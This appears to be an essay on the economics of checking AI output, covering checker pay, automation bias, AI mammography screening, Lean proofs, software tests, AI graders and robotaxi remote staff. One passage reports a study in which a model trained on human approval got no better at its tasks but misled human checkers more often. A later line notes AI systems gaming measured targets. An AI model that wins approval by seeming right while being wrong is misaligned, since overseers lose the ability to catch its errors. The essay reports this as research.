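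They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15–25% more per hour from AI work than from their main jobs. The quarter with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials earned 35–50% more, while people doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra.

The data come from micro1, a company that supplies this kind of labour and gains if customers believe it is scarce. The comparison with workers' main jobs also relies on self-reported earnings. If workers left out benefits, the average premium may disappear once those are counted. Benefits make up about 30% of the cost of a private-sector employee in the United States, so a contractor without them needs about 43% more than an employee's hourly wage to match the employee's total compensation. Differences in pay between easy and hard tasks at one point in time also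 don't show that checking becomes more expensive as models improve.

If Esposito and Zhang are right, though, scarcity would help the experts who keep their work but weaken the claim that people are the cheaper verifiers. If the only person able to judge a batch of prices charged $400 an hour, the $400 simulation from the earlier example would be the better buy because it catches more errors, although neither would be worth its price. With computing getting cheaper and capable checkers getting more expensive, simulation would become the better choice sooner than falling computing costs alone suggest.

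### Time spent checking

Surveys suggest that office workers lose much of the time AI saves them to checking and fixing its work. In one, workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent more than six hours checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts (Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*). Another estimated that correcting and rewriting AI output took almost 40% of the time saved (BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output*).

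A third survey, of small and medium-sized firms, is harder to interpret. The headline of Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, puts reviewing time at 26% of the time saved, but the article puts it at 26% of the time spent using AI. The firms that spent longest on reworking also tended to report the largest savings, possibly because they use AI for more of their work.

Workers told Epoch AI that they used 66% of AI output unchanged or with minor revisions, and made heavier revisions to another 27%. These figures don't measure how much workers checked, since a lawyer may read a contract for an hour and change nothing.

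Many of these figures come from firms with a commercial interest in the results. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects results from Sage, Insightsoftware and Foxit, which all make business software and can market it as the answer to untrustworthy AI. The surveys also leave out how long the work took before AI, so readers can't calculate the verification share from them.

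People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* treats the trial as a case where the work of checking outweighed the benefit. But screen recordings showed that the programmers spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, so checking explains at most part of the slowdown.

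That trial used tools from early 2025, and its result no longer applies to current ones. In a follow-up with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026), the ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task took. METR didn't measure checking time separately in the follow-up, so the best direct measurement is still the 9% from the older trial.

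### Knowing when to stop

The time and attention people spend checking whether they can rely on AI output is often called the verification burden. It is large partly because a checker who finds nothing wrong doesn't know whether to stop, since the work may be sound or the checker may have missed a mistake.

Whether the supermarket chain should pay for a second check depends on how often the AI is right, which the checker can't see. If the AI gets 90% of batches right, a batch that the manager approves after an hour's check still has about a 2% chance of being bad. A second hour, by an equally good colleague who makes unrelated errors, would on average prevent $35 of loss, throw away $10 of good work and cost $60, so the chain should stop after one hour. If the AI gets only 70% right, an approved batch has an 8% chance of being bad, and the second hour would leave the chain about $60 better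 off on average.

So the manager needs to know how often the AI is wrong and how many errors a first check misses. The manager can estimate the second number by having two people check the same work independently. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second person caught two thirds of the first person's errors, so the 10 they found are probably about two thirds of all the errors, which makes 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. Using two people doubles the cost of checking, and the estimate will be too low if some errors are so subtle that both people miss them.

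Using cheaper reviewers often doesn't solve the problem. *The Verification Shift* (2026), a note from the University of Hong Kong, points out that a reviewer has to understand the work well enough to challenge it, which usually requires an experienced employee. It adds that reviewers rewarded for speed tend to approve whatever they receive. In the formula for the value of a check, such approvals lower both the cost and the share of errors caught, but only the lower cost appears in the accounts.

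### Why checkers miss errors

People also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

This changes the earlier calculation, which assumed that the manager would keep catching 80% of bad batches as the AI improved. When the AI is 95% accurate, checking gains the chain about $10 a batch if the manager still catches 80%, but loses it about $10 if the manager's attention has slipped and the rate is 60%. Human checking may therefore stop being worthwhile sooner than the formula implies, while some of the errors it was meant to catch are still getting through. Airports insert fake images of weapons into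 X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. A supermarket could do the same with deliberately bad prices.

Seeing the AI's answer first can cause more errors than boredom does, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when the evidence is against it. This tendency is called automation bias. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

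Some output is too long or too difficult for the person checking it. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a language model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. They then trained the model with human approval as the reward. The trained model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. So human checks can miss more errors when developers have used similar checks to train the model.

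More time would help checkers with long answers, but not with answers beyond their knowledge. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that AI developers already face the second problem in training. A company with that problem has to find a rarer expert or a different kind of check.

### Replacing a second reader

Breast cancer screening is a good test of whether a machine can take over checking from humans, because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to screening in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest scores. These radiologists could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked as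 suspicious.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's report on the trial. That is about 112 readings for every 100 women, instead of the 200 needed when two radiologists read each woman's images.

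In terms of the supermarket's formula, the check caught more errors without wrongly rejecting more good work, and it took much less human time. Dratsch and colleagues had shown that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists, but in practice the benefit of the AI's help outweighed this harm, presumably because its suggestions were usually right.

A higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that women benefit, because some of the extra cancers found may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. A drop in cancers appearing between screenings would be better evidence. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, but a difference that small could be due to chance. At least one radiologist also checked every woman's scans, so the trial doesn't show what would happen with none.

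Even so, this is strong evidence against premise 4 for one kind of work. The AI learned from old images whose outcomes doctors already knew, so it didn't have to simulate how a tumour grows. Once that record existed, human checkers were not the cheaper option, and they lost checking work to the AI.

### More papers than moderators can screen

Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. They check that a paper is genuine scholarship in the right subject, not that its results are correct. Submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described as a stopgap in response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026).

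The limit on submissions per author didn't bring the total down. In October arXiv received 42,152 papers, then a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit didn't affect the many researchers who had never posted more than two papers a month.

arXiv's volunteer checkers charge nothing, but there are too few of them. A company could offer higher pay to attract more checkers, whereas arXiv has to find more qualified researchers willing to work for free. It chose instead to limit submissions with a rule that a computer can apply without reading the paper. The rule rejects a researcher's third good paper along with insubstantial ones.

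The supermarket's formula leaves this problem out because it looks at one batch at a time. When batches arrive at random and the time needed to check them varies, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 ÷ (batches the manager can check per hour − batches arriving per hour).

Suppose the manager can check one batch of price lists an hour, or 40 in a working week. If 32 batches arrive each week, each takes an average of five working hours to be checked, including the wait. If 38 arrive, the average is 20 hours. Above 40, the backlog keeps growing. An AI that produces about a fifth more price lists can quadruple the delay, even though the manager's hour still costs $60. A simulation has much less of this problem because the chain can rent more computers in an afternoon.

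### Where future checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms that automate entry-level jobs save money now but will have fewer people able to check AI later, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it. They call this problem the "missing junior loop". No single firm has much reason to prevent it, since the junior employees it trains may leave for a competitor.

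Some evidence supports the link between doing work and being able to judge it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a checker needs most. But AI users who asked for explanations as well as finished code learned more than those who asked only for code.

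Experienced people may lose skill too. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI for spotting growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate in procedures done without AI was 22.4%. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

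Other evidence, however, suggests that AI can help beginners learn. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support agents who received suggestions from an AI, and found that beginners gained most. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of their extra speed, so they had learned something from it. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect practice in simulations to shorten training, as flight simulators do for pilots. Firms could then train checkers without giving them routine work, if someone paid for the training. None of these studies follows people long enough to show whether those who start their careers with AI become good checkers ten years later.

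The second threat to the supply of checkers is what Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". When experts correct an AI's work or write down what a good answer looks like, they produce training data that can replace them. Each expert still gains by selling this knowledge, because a colleague will probably sell it if they don't. Katya had already lost her marketing work to AI when Mercor offered to pay her to teach AI to do it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals and underemployed writers, who can hardly afford to refuse such offers.

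The way developers use experts' work fits this account. According to Barber and Denain, a developer may discard a task once its model succeeds about 70% of the time, and buy harder ones. One of their interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might already be shrinking. Total spending is still growing, but it would also grow if developers were using up one profession's knowledge after another.

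Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds public tests of AI for only 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5%. However, Mercor sells such tests, and its map leaves out private tests and those that AI has already mastered. A task that looks untested on the map may therefore already have a test.

Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, make the case that experts will always have more to teach. Ali Ansari runs micro1, and Esposito and Zhang are co-authors, so the paper comes from the same circle as the pay data. It treats what AI has learned from people as a stock that wears out, because laws, products and customers' wishes change. In the long run, the share of all labour that goes into maintaining this stock is

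γδ ÷ (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ)).

Here δ is the fraction of the stock that goes out of date each year, γ is the percentage by which output rises when the stock grows by 1%, 1 − α is the corresponding figure for ordinary labour, and r is the interest rate. The share is above zero whenever any of the stock goes out of date. With γ = 0.05, δ = 0.2, 1 − α = 2/3 and r = 0.05, it is 5.7%. Ansari and colleagues estimate 5–7%.

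Changing tastes and rules are a good reason to expect some lasting demand for updating. A price list that suited last year's shoppers may not suit this year's, and last year's marking scheme won't detect the change. But people are certain to do the updating in the model only because it allows nothing except human labour to add to the stock. If an AI could revise the marking scheme after reading a new law, or learn shoppers' new tastes from till data, the stock would still wear out every year, but the human share of the work could fall to zero.

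## Checks that need neither a simulation nor a paid human

The argument compares simulations with people, but many everyday checks use neither. A thermometer, for example, shows whether the supermarket's freezers are cold enough. If checks like this cover most work, the price of simulation has little effect on employment. This is probably the most serious objection to the argument, and its strength depends on which errors these checks catch and how much work people must do to set them up.

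### Proofs a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments. In Lean, a proof assistant that many mathematicians use, an author writes a statement and its proof in a language precise enough for a computer to process. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by a fixed rule from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. As Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains, the guarantee that a proof is correct depends on this kernel, so it holds even if the AI that wrote the proof is unreliable.

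In August 2026, Anthropic used Lean to check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them found a serious gap, which took about a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of AI agents took 11 days to write a 13-million-line version that Lean could check from beginning to end. People helped with the mathematics only by occasionally telling the agents what to prove next.

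Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has £1 million for a five-year project on the same theorem. He ran the check independently and reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it took nearly 20 times as long as checking Mathlib, Lean's main library, on a machine with 96 processor cores. The check took a lot of computing but simulated nothing, and Buzzard didn't have to follow the argument line by line. He wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million.

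Costs are falling quickly, though. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents produced a proof one seventh as long in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. The agents started with more help, including 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier run.

The company Axiom has done the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published record. People still did a good deal of directing, and the project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized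 in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors.

In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimates how much labour AI saves in putting proofs into a proof assistant. By an old rule of thumb, one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, a 166-page OpenAI paper would take 132,800 hours of work, and OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Cook calls this a ten-thousandfold fall in cost, but it compares hours of labour with elapsed time, and the computing also cost money.

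### Proving the wrong thing

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows a, b and c to be zero. The statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it and the mistake does no harm. A mistake that makes the statement easier than intended is more dangerous, because the AI may prove it and Lean will accept the proof.

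Anthropic used a program called Comparator to check its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem against the one in Mathlib, which experts had already checked. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, Comparator confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both versions and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, then runs the proof through the kernel again.

The classification of finite simple groups is harder to match, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain most of the definitions it needs. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the groups on the list, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional ones. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. Even so, those lines are only about 1/7,700 of the whole, and a specialist reading an assumed 50 lines an hour could get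 through them in about three weeks.

Sometimes a mismatch between the Lean code and the paper is easy to see. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have been misled.

Lean can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made two ways of evaluating the same piece of text give different answers. That contradiction let Lean prove any statement, even a false one. Its developers fixed the bug within five days. Rechecking proofs with an independent kernel reduces this risk and can be quick. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* records one that rechecks all of Mathlib in 37 minutes.

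Outside mathematics, logical checks work best on narrow questions. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, automatic solvers run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's storage service, which is possible because each question can be written in a simple logical language. The supermarket chain could use the same approach to show that no price is below cost and that no large pack costs more per kilo than a small one. It could not prove that shoppers will accept the new prices, because nobody can write down a complete set of rules for what they will accept.

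### Code that passes its tests

Correct work can still be rejected. Anthropic acknowledges that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Correct software can be rejected too, and the checks for its correctness are weaker than those for proofs. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A computer can run thousands of tests in minutes, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

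METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures the gap Reed pointed to on SWE-bench between the code that automatic graders accept and the code that maintainers would accept. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into open-source projects, to review 296 repairs by five AI models without telling them who or what had written the code. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, and models scored on average 24 percentage points lower from the maintainers than from the automatic grader.

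Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other repairs didn't fix the original problem, or fixed it but broke something else. The tests missed all of these faults.

The maintainers were far from perfect verifiers too. They approved only 68% of the human-written repairs METR showed them, all of which their projects had already accepted. METR's "roughly half" allows for this inconsistency by treating 68% as a perfect score. Without the allowance, the AI's results look worse. But experienced maintainers rejected about a third of the work their own projects had once accepted, so human judgement isn't a fixed standard to measure tests against. In the supermarket's formula, the maintainers have a much higher f than the pricing manager, who wrongly rejects only 2% of good batches.

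Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from open-source projects may be too strict, because developers wrote them for one particular change, so they fail other correct solutions. METR checked 27 problems for this and found it in only one, but people had already screened that benchmark for such tests.

The rejection rate is probably lower today. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress since. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults.

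### Laboratory instruments

A physical measurement can settle questions that no proof or test can. In November 2026, OpenAI announced laboratory results for proteins designed with its GPT-6 models, and about 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. To measure binding, a laboratory typically orders DNA that encodes the design, uses cells or cell extract to make the protein, and passes it over a sensor coated with the target. The sensor's signal changes if the protein sticks.

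No one had to judge whether a design looked promising. A hit rate of 11% was good enough because testing costs little compared with the value of a working protein. At that rate, a laboratory needs to test about 9 designs on average to find one that binds, and 26 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The hit rate doesn't measure how much of the laboratory work people did. If a technician spends four hours preparing a plate of 96 designs, that is two and a half minutes per design, or about 23 minutes for each one that binds. Robots can reduce this time further. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 plan more than 36,000 reactions in an automated laboratory, but people still handled the reagents and improved the procedures. People in such a laboratory contribute manual work and maintenance more than judgement, so their work may last only until robots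 get better.

A person or a piece of software has to interpret an instrument's readings. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley where robots mixed and heated powders and software identified the products from X-ray measurements. They reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues reviewed the measurements and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had made no new materials. The software had probably mistaken known compounds for new ones. The X-ray instrument had worked properly, and it took human experts to find the error.

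A measurement may also answer only part of the question. A test in a dish can show that a protein binds its target, but finding out whether the protein helps patients takes years. *Grounded Scaling* argues that in areas like this, the slowest physical test limits how fast AI can improve itself, however much computing it has. But a long wait doesn't create much work for people. A crop trial, for example, takes a whole summer even if hardly anyone visits the field.

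### Small releases

Software companies often test a change by releasing it to about 1% of users. A program compares errors, speed and sales for that group with those for everyone else. If the group's results are worse, the program can restore the old version before anyone at the company looks at them.

Testing a change on live users works best when there are many of them. Suppose 5% of visitors to an online shop buy something, and a new checkout page lowers that to 4.5%. Detecting the drop reliably takes about 30,000 visitors to each version. A shop with a million visitors a day can finish the test in one day by showing the new page to 3% of visitors, while a shop with 1,000 a day would need two months.

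The supermarket's ten-shop trial follows the same principle. A bad batch that would lose $2,000 across 300 shops loses about $67 in ten. Since one batch in ten is bad, the trial costs the chain an average of about $7 a batch, much less than the manager's $60. The only other drawback is the six-week wait.

Such trials are a poor choice when the harm can't be undone, as with a fatal dose of a drug. Researchers do test treatments on people, but only after laboratory work, with their consent and under close supervision, all of which takes a lot of paid labour. Consent is also a problem when testing new software in driverless cars, because pedestrians haven't agreed to take part.

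Releasing a change to a few users first also works only if any damage stays contained. In 2017, an Amazon employee trying to take a few storage servers offline mistyped a command and removed far more, disrupting many websites for hours. The damage from a computer virus or a leaked customer database can't be confined to 1% of users either.

Rare and slow harms are even harder to detect, because the trial looks like a success. If none of 10,000 users has an accident, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 accidents among ten million users. A price rise that slowly drives away loyal customers may do little visible damage in a six-week trial.

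### Customers who check for nothing

Markets keep producing feedback after the trial ends. *Grounded Scaling*, a paper from the online retailer Alibaba, proposes using payments and deliveries to check each step of an AI agent's work. An agent buying parts for a factory has to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes to the product, negotiate, pay and confirm delivery. If each step goes right 90% of the time, all six go right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

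Checking each step makes the agent much more likely to complete the purchase. If it learns of every failure immediately and can try again with the same odds of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole purchase 94% of the time. The check has to compare the result with the facts, not just test for consistency, because a stock system can give the same wrong number on every request.

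Alibaba runs the kind of marketplaces that *Grounded Scaling* recommends, so it has an interest in the paper's conclusion. *Grounded Scaling* proposes experiments that could prove that conclusion wrong, such as comparing AI trained on real trade with AI trained only in simulations.

A cleared payment shows that someone bought the product, not that they were satisfied with it. Returns and repeat purchases are more informative, but only if customers can judge what they bought. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after buying them. Shoppers know whether they like a mustard, but someone who takes a vitamin for ten years will never know whether it prevented a heart attack. Customers are also bad at checking for harm to other people, such as pollution from the factory that made the mustard.

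Customers who check a firm's work spend their own time on it without pay. If a million people each spend two minutes sorting out a wrong bill, they put in more than 33,000 hours that no firm records as labour. A firm may therefore rely on its customers even when a paid check would cost society less.

### AI that grades AI

Many firms will want to ask another AI whether the work is good. AI graders are fast and cheap, and they can read every line of a long contract. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

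That result is about preferences, and AI graders have been less reliable at judging which answer is correct. Sijun Tan and colleagues tested this on difficult questions in 2024. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, although o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, was right about three quarters of the time. Current models are much stronger, but they still have weaknesses where no clear answer exists. In METR's November 2026 tests, AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

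Agreement rates can also mislead. If 90% of price batches are good, a grader that approves everything agrees with a perfect judge 90% of the time but catches no errors. The chain needs to know what share of bad batches the grader catches and what share of good ones it wrongly rejects.

By that standard, an AI grader doesn't have to be very good to replace the manager. Suppose it costs almost nothing and, like the manager, wrongly rejects 2% of good batches. The manager catches 80% of bad batches, but the grader is the better choice if it catches more than half. At 60%, it prevents $120 of loss per batch and throws away $9 of good work, for a net gain of $111, compared with $91 for the manager. Paying the manager to check the batches the grader approved would then roughly break even, as long as the two made unrelated errors.

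Graders may not make unrelated errors, especially if they resemble the AI whose work they check. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine*, split the error of an imperfect grader into two parts:

grade − true quality = noise + bias.

Averaging many grades removes noise but not bias, and training a model to score well with a biased grader makes the problem worse. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several known biases of AI graders, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own work. It also cites evidence that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

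Suppose three graders each miss 20% of bad batches, and the chain rejects a batch if any of them flags it. If their errors are unrelated, fewer than 1% of bad batches get past all three. If half of each grader's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 10% get past all three, and adding more graders with the same blind spot barely helps.

Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots are a large problem, and some measurements support this assumption. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors make AI checking less valuable than its price suggests, but still useful. Human checkers can share blind spots too, particularly if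 they trained at the same firm or have all seen the AI's answer first.

The chain can find out how good its grader is by having the manager check a random 5% of batches, which costs an average of $3 a batch. It can also give the grader something to measure, such as till data, so the verdict doesn't rest on the model's opinion alone.

### Arranging work so that it is easy to check

Firms can also change the work to suit the checks they have. Zhou, Wang and colleagues use video games as an example. A game engine, the software that runs a game's world, can test automatically whether objects overlap, whether a character can reach the exit and whether the scripts run, but only a developer can decide whether a scene has the right mood. If the engine checks everything that has a definite answer, the developer only has to judge the mood. On a test of 200 scene edits, a model trained with both kinds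 of feedback did better than the alternatives.

Liu and colleagues propose saving human checks for reuse. An AI that recommends a software design would attach its claims, the evidence for them and the conditions under which the claims hold. An engineer's approval would then stay on record for the next user. This could spread the cost of an afternoon of expert review over hundreds of decisions. Liu and colleagues give no measurements of the savings, and an old approval may be wrong in a new situation.

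Making mistakes easier to undo may help more than making them easier to find. Suppose electronic shelf labels let the chain reverse a bad batch within days of seeing the till data, cutting the loss from $2,000 to $300. The chain then earns an average of $420 a batch by using every batch unchecked, compared with $341 when the manager checks batches under the old system. The labels are a good investment if they cost less than $79 a batch. Paying for an hour of the manager's time is no longer worthwhile, because it would prevent only $24 of loss.

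Rearranging work in this way has drawbacks. A chain that allows only changes it can measure within a week may never try a policy that builds loyalty over five years. There is also the risk of Goodhart's law, since staff, as much as AI systems, may improve the measured result without improving what it is meant to track.

If one of these checks misses a mistake, because a statement in Lean has the wrong meaning or a sensor fails, only a person or a firm can pay compensation, lose a licence or explain the mistake in court. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect some firms to sell "Liability-as-a-Service", in which they guarantee the results of AI work and pay if it goes wrong. Such a firm needs capital and good records of past failures, but it doesn't need a person to inspect each piece of work.

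## What costly verification implies for jobs

Even if none of these cheaper checks is good enough and people have to keep checking AI's work indefinitely, that alone wouldn't keep them all employed. Under Premise 5, people have a role, but the number of jobs depends on how many hours that role takes and how much more customers buy once AI has made the product cheaper.

### From hours to jobs

Let v be the verification share, and suppose AI does everything except the checking at almost no cost. Each unit of output then takes v times as many human hours as before, so output per human hour rises by a factor of 1/v. In the supermarket's pricing department, where v was 15%, the same staff could produce at most 6.7 times as many price lists. The actual gain would be smaller, because staff would also spend time writing instructions for the AI and redoing rejected work.

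If wages are the only cost and competition makes prices follow costs, the price also falls to v times its old level. The effect on sales depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, sales become v^(−e) times their old level, and the hours worked, as a share of the old hours, become

v × v^(−e) = v^(1 − e).

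| Verification share | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 100% | 141% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 32% | 100% | 316% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

With a verification share of 0.1 and an elasticity of 0.5, two thirds of the hours disappear even though people still do all the checking. A limit on automating tasks therefore doesn't limit job losses. The pricing department may be closer to the first column. If the chain wants no more price lists than before, the department's work falls from 1,000 hours a month to 150.

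In the last column, costly verification keeps employment lower. Cutting the share from 0.5 to 0.1 more than doubles the hours worked, because the lower price attracts so many more buyers. Costly verification protects employment where demand responds weakly to price and reduces it elsewhere.

The formula overstates how many hours of human work would remain in most industries, because wages are only part of the price. If the work that AI takes over accounts for 40% of the price, a verification share of 0.1 lowers the price by 36%, not 90%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then nearly double and hours fall to 20% of their old level, whereas the simple formula predicts that hours triple. Hours would stay at their old level only if the elasticity were above 5. If the firm has no competitors and doesn't change its price, sales stay the same and hours fall to 10% of their old level.

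Employment has grown during automation before. The economist James Bessen found that machines removed 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of American weavers rose. Cloth had been so expensive that most people owned little of it, so they bought much more when the price fell. Once people had plenty of clothes, further price cuts led them to buy little extra cloth, and textile jobs declined. The response of demand to lower prices, which saves jobs at first, can weaken as the product gets cheaper.

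### Checking less of the work

So far v has been fixed, but firms have good reasons to reduce it, for example by checking only a sample. If the manager checks 300 randomly chosen batches and all of them are good, the chain can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 is bad. The sample size hardly depends on the number of batches, so the same 300 hours of checking could cover 3,000 batches or three million, and the human share of the work approaches zero as output grows.

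The sample has to be repeated whenever the AI or shoppers' behavior changes. It measures how often the AI is wrong but doesn't show which batches are wrong, so it is little use where a single error could be a disaster. Where errors only cost money, a more reliable AI can remove the need for routine checks, as it did for the pricing manager above an accuracy of about 96%.

Another way is to have the AI refer uncertain cases to a person, so that one person can look after many machines. A larger operation needs fewer people per machine. Since cases arrive at random, a company needs some spare staff to handle them promptly, and a common rule is to add twice the square root of the average number who are busy. If 49 people are busy on average, the company needs 49 + 14 = 63. With four times as many machines, 196 are busy and it needs 196 + 28 = 224, about 3.6 times as many.

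### Seventy people for 3,000 robotaxis

Robotaxis offer a rare chance to estimate v for a whole occupation. A conventional taxi needs one driver whenever it is on the road. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars.

The ratio understates the remaining human work because not every car is on the road all day. Miles are a better basis for comparison. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars drive just over four million miles a week. If human taxi drivers average 15 miles an hour, including waiting time, they would need about 267,000 hours to drive those miles. The remote team's hours are about 4.4% of that, or less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. If the team's hours grew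 in proportion to miles, Waymo would have to drive about 23 times as many miles before the team worked as many hours as human drivers would need for today's miles.

The team responds to requests from the cars rather than watching them. When a car contacts the team in an ambiguous situation, someone replies within seconds, and the car decides whether to follow the advice. Driverless trucks work in a similar way. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers, Aurora's trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. In a letter in the same file, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person replies, and that requests per mile have fallen materially. It expects staffing to change accordingly.

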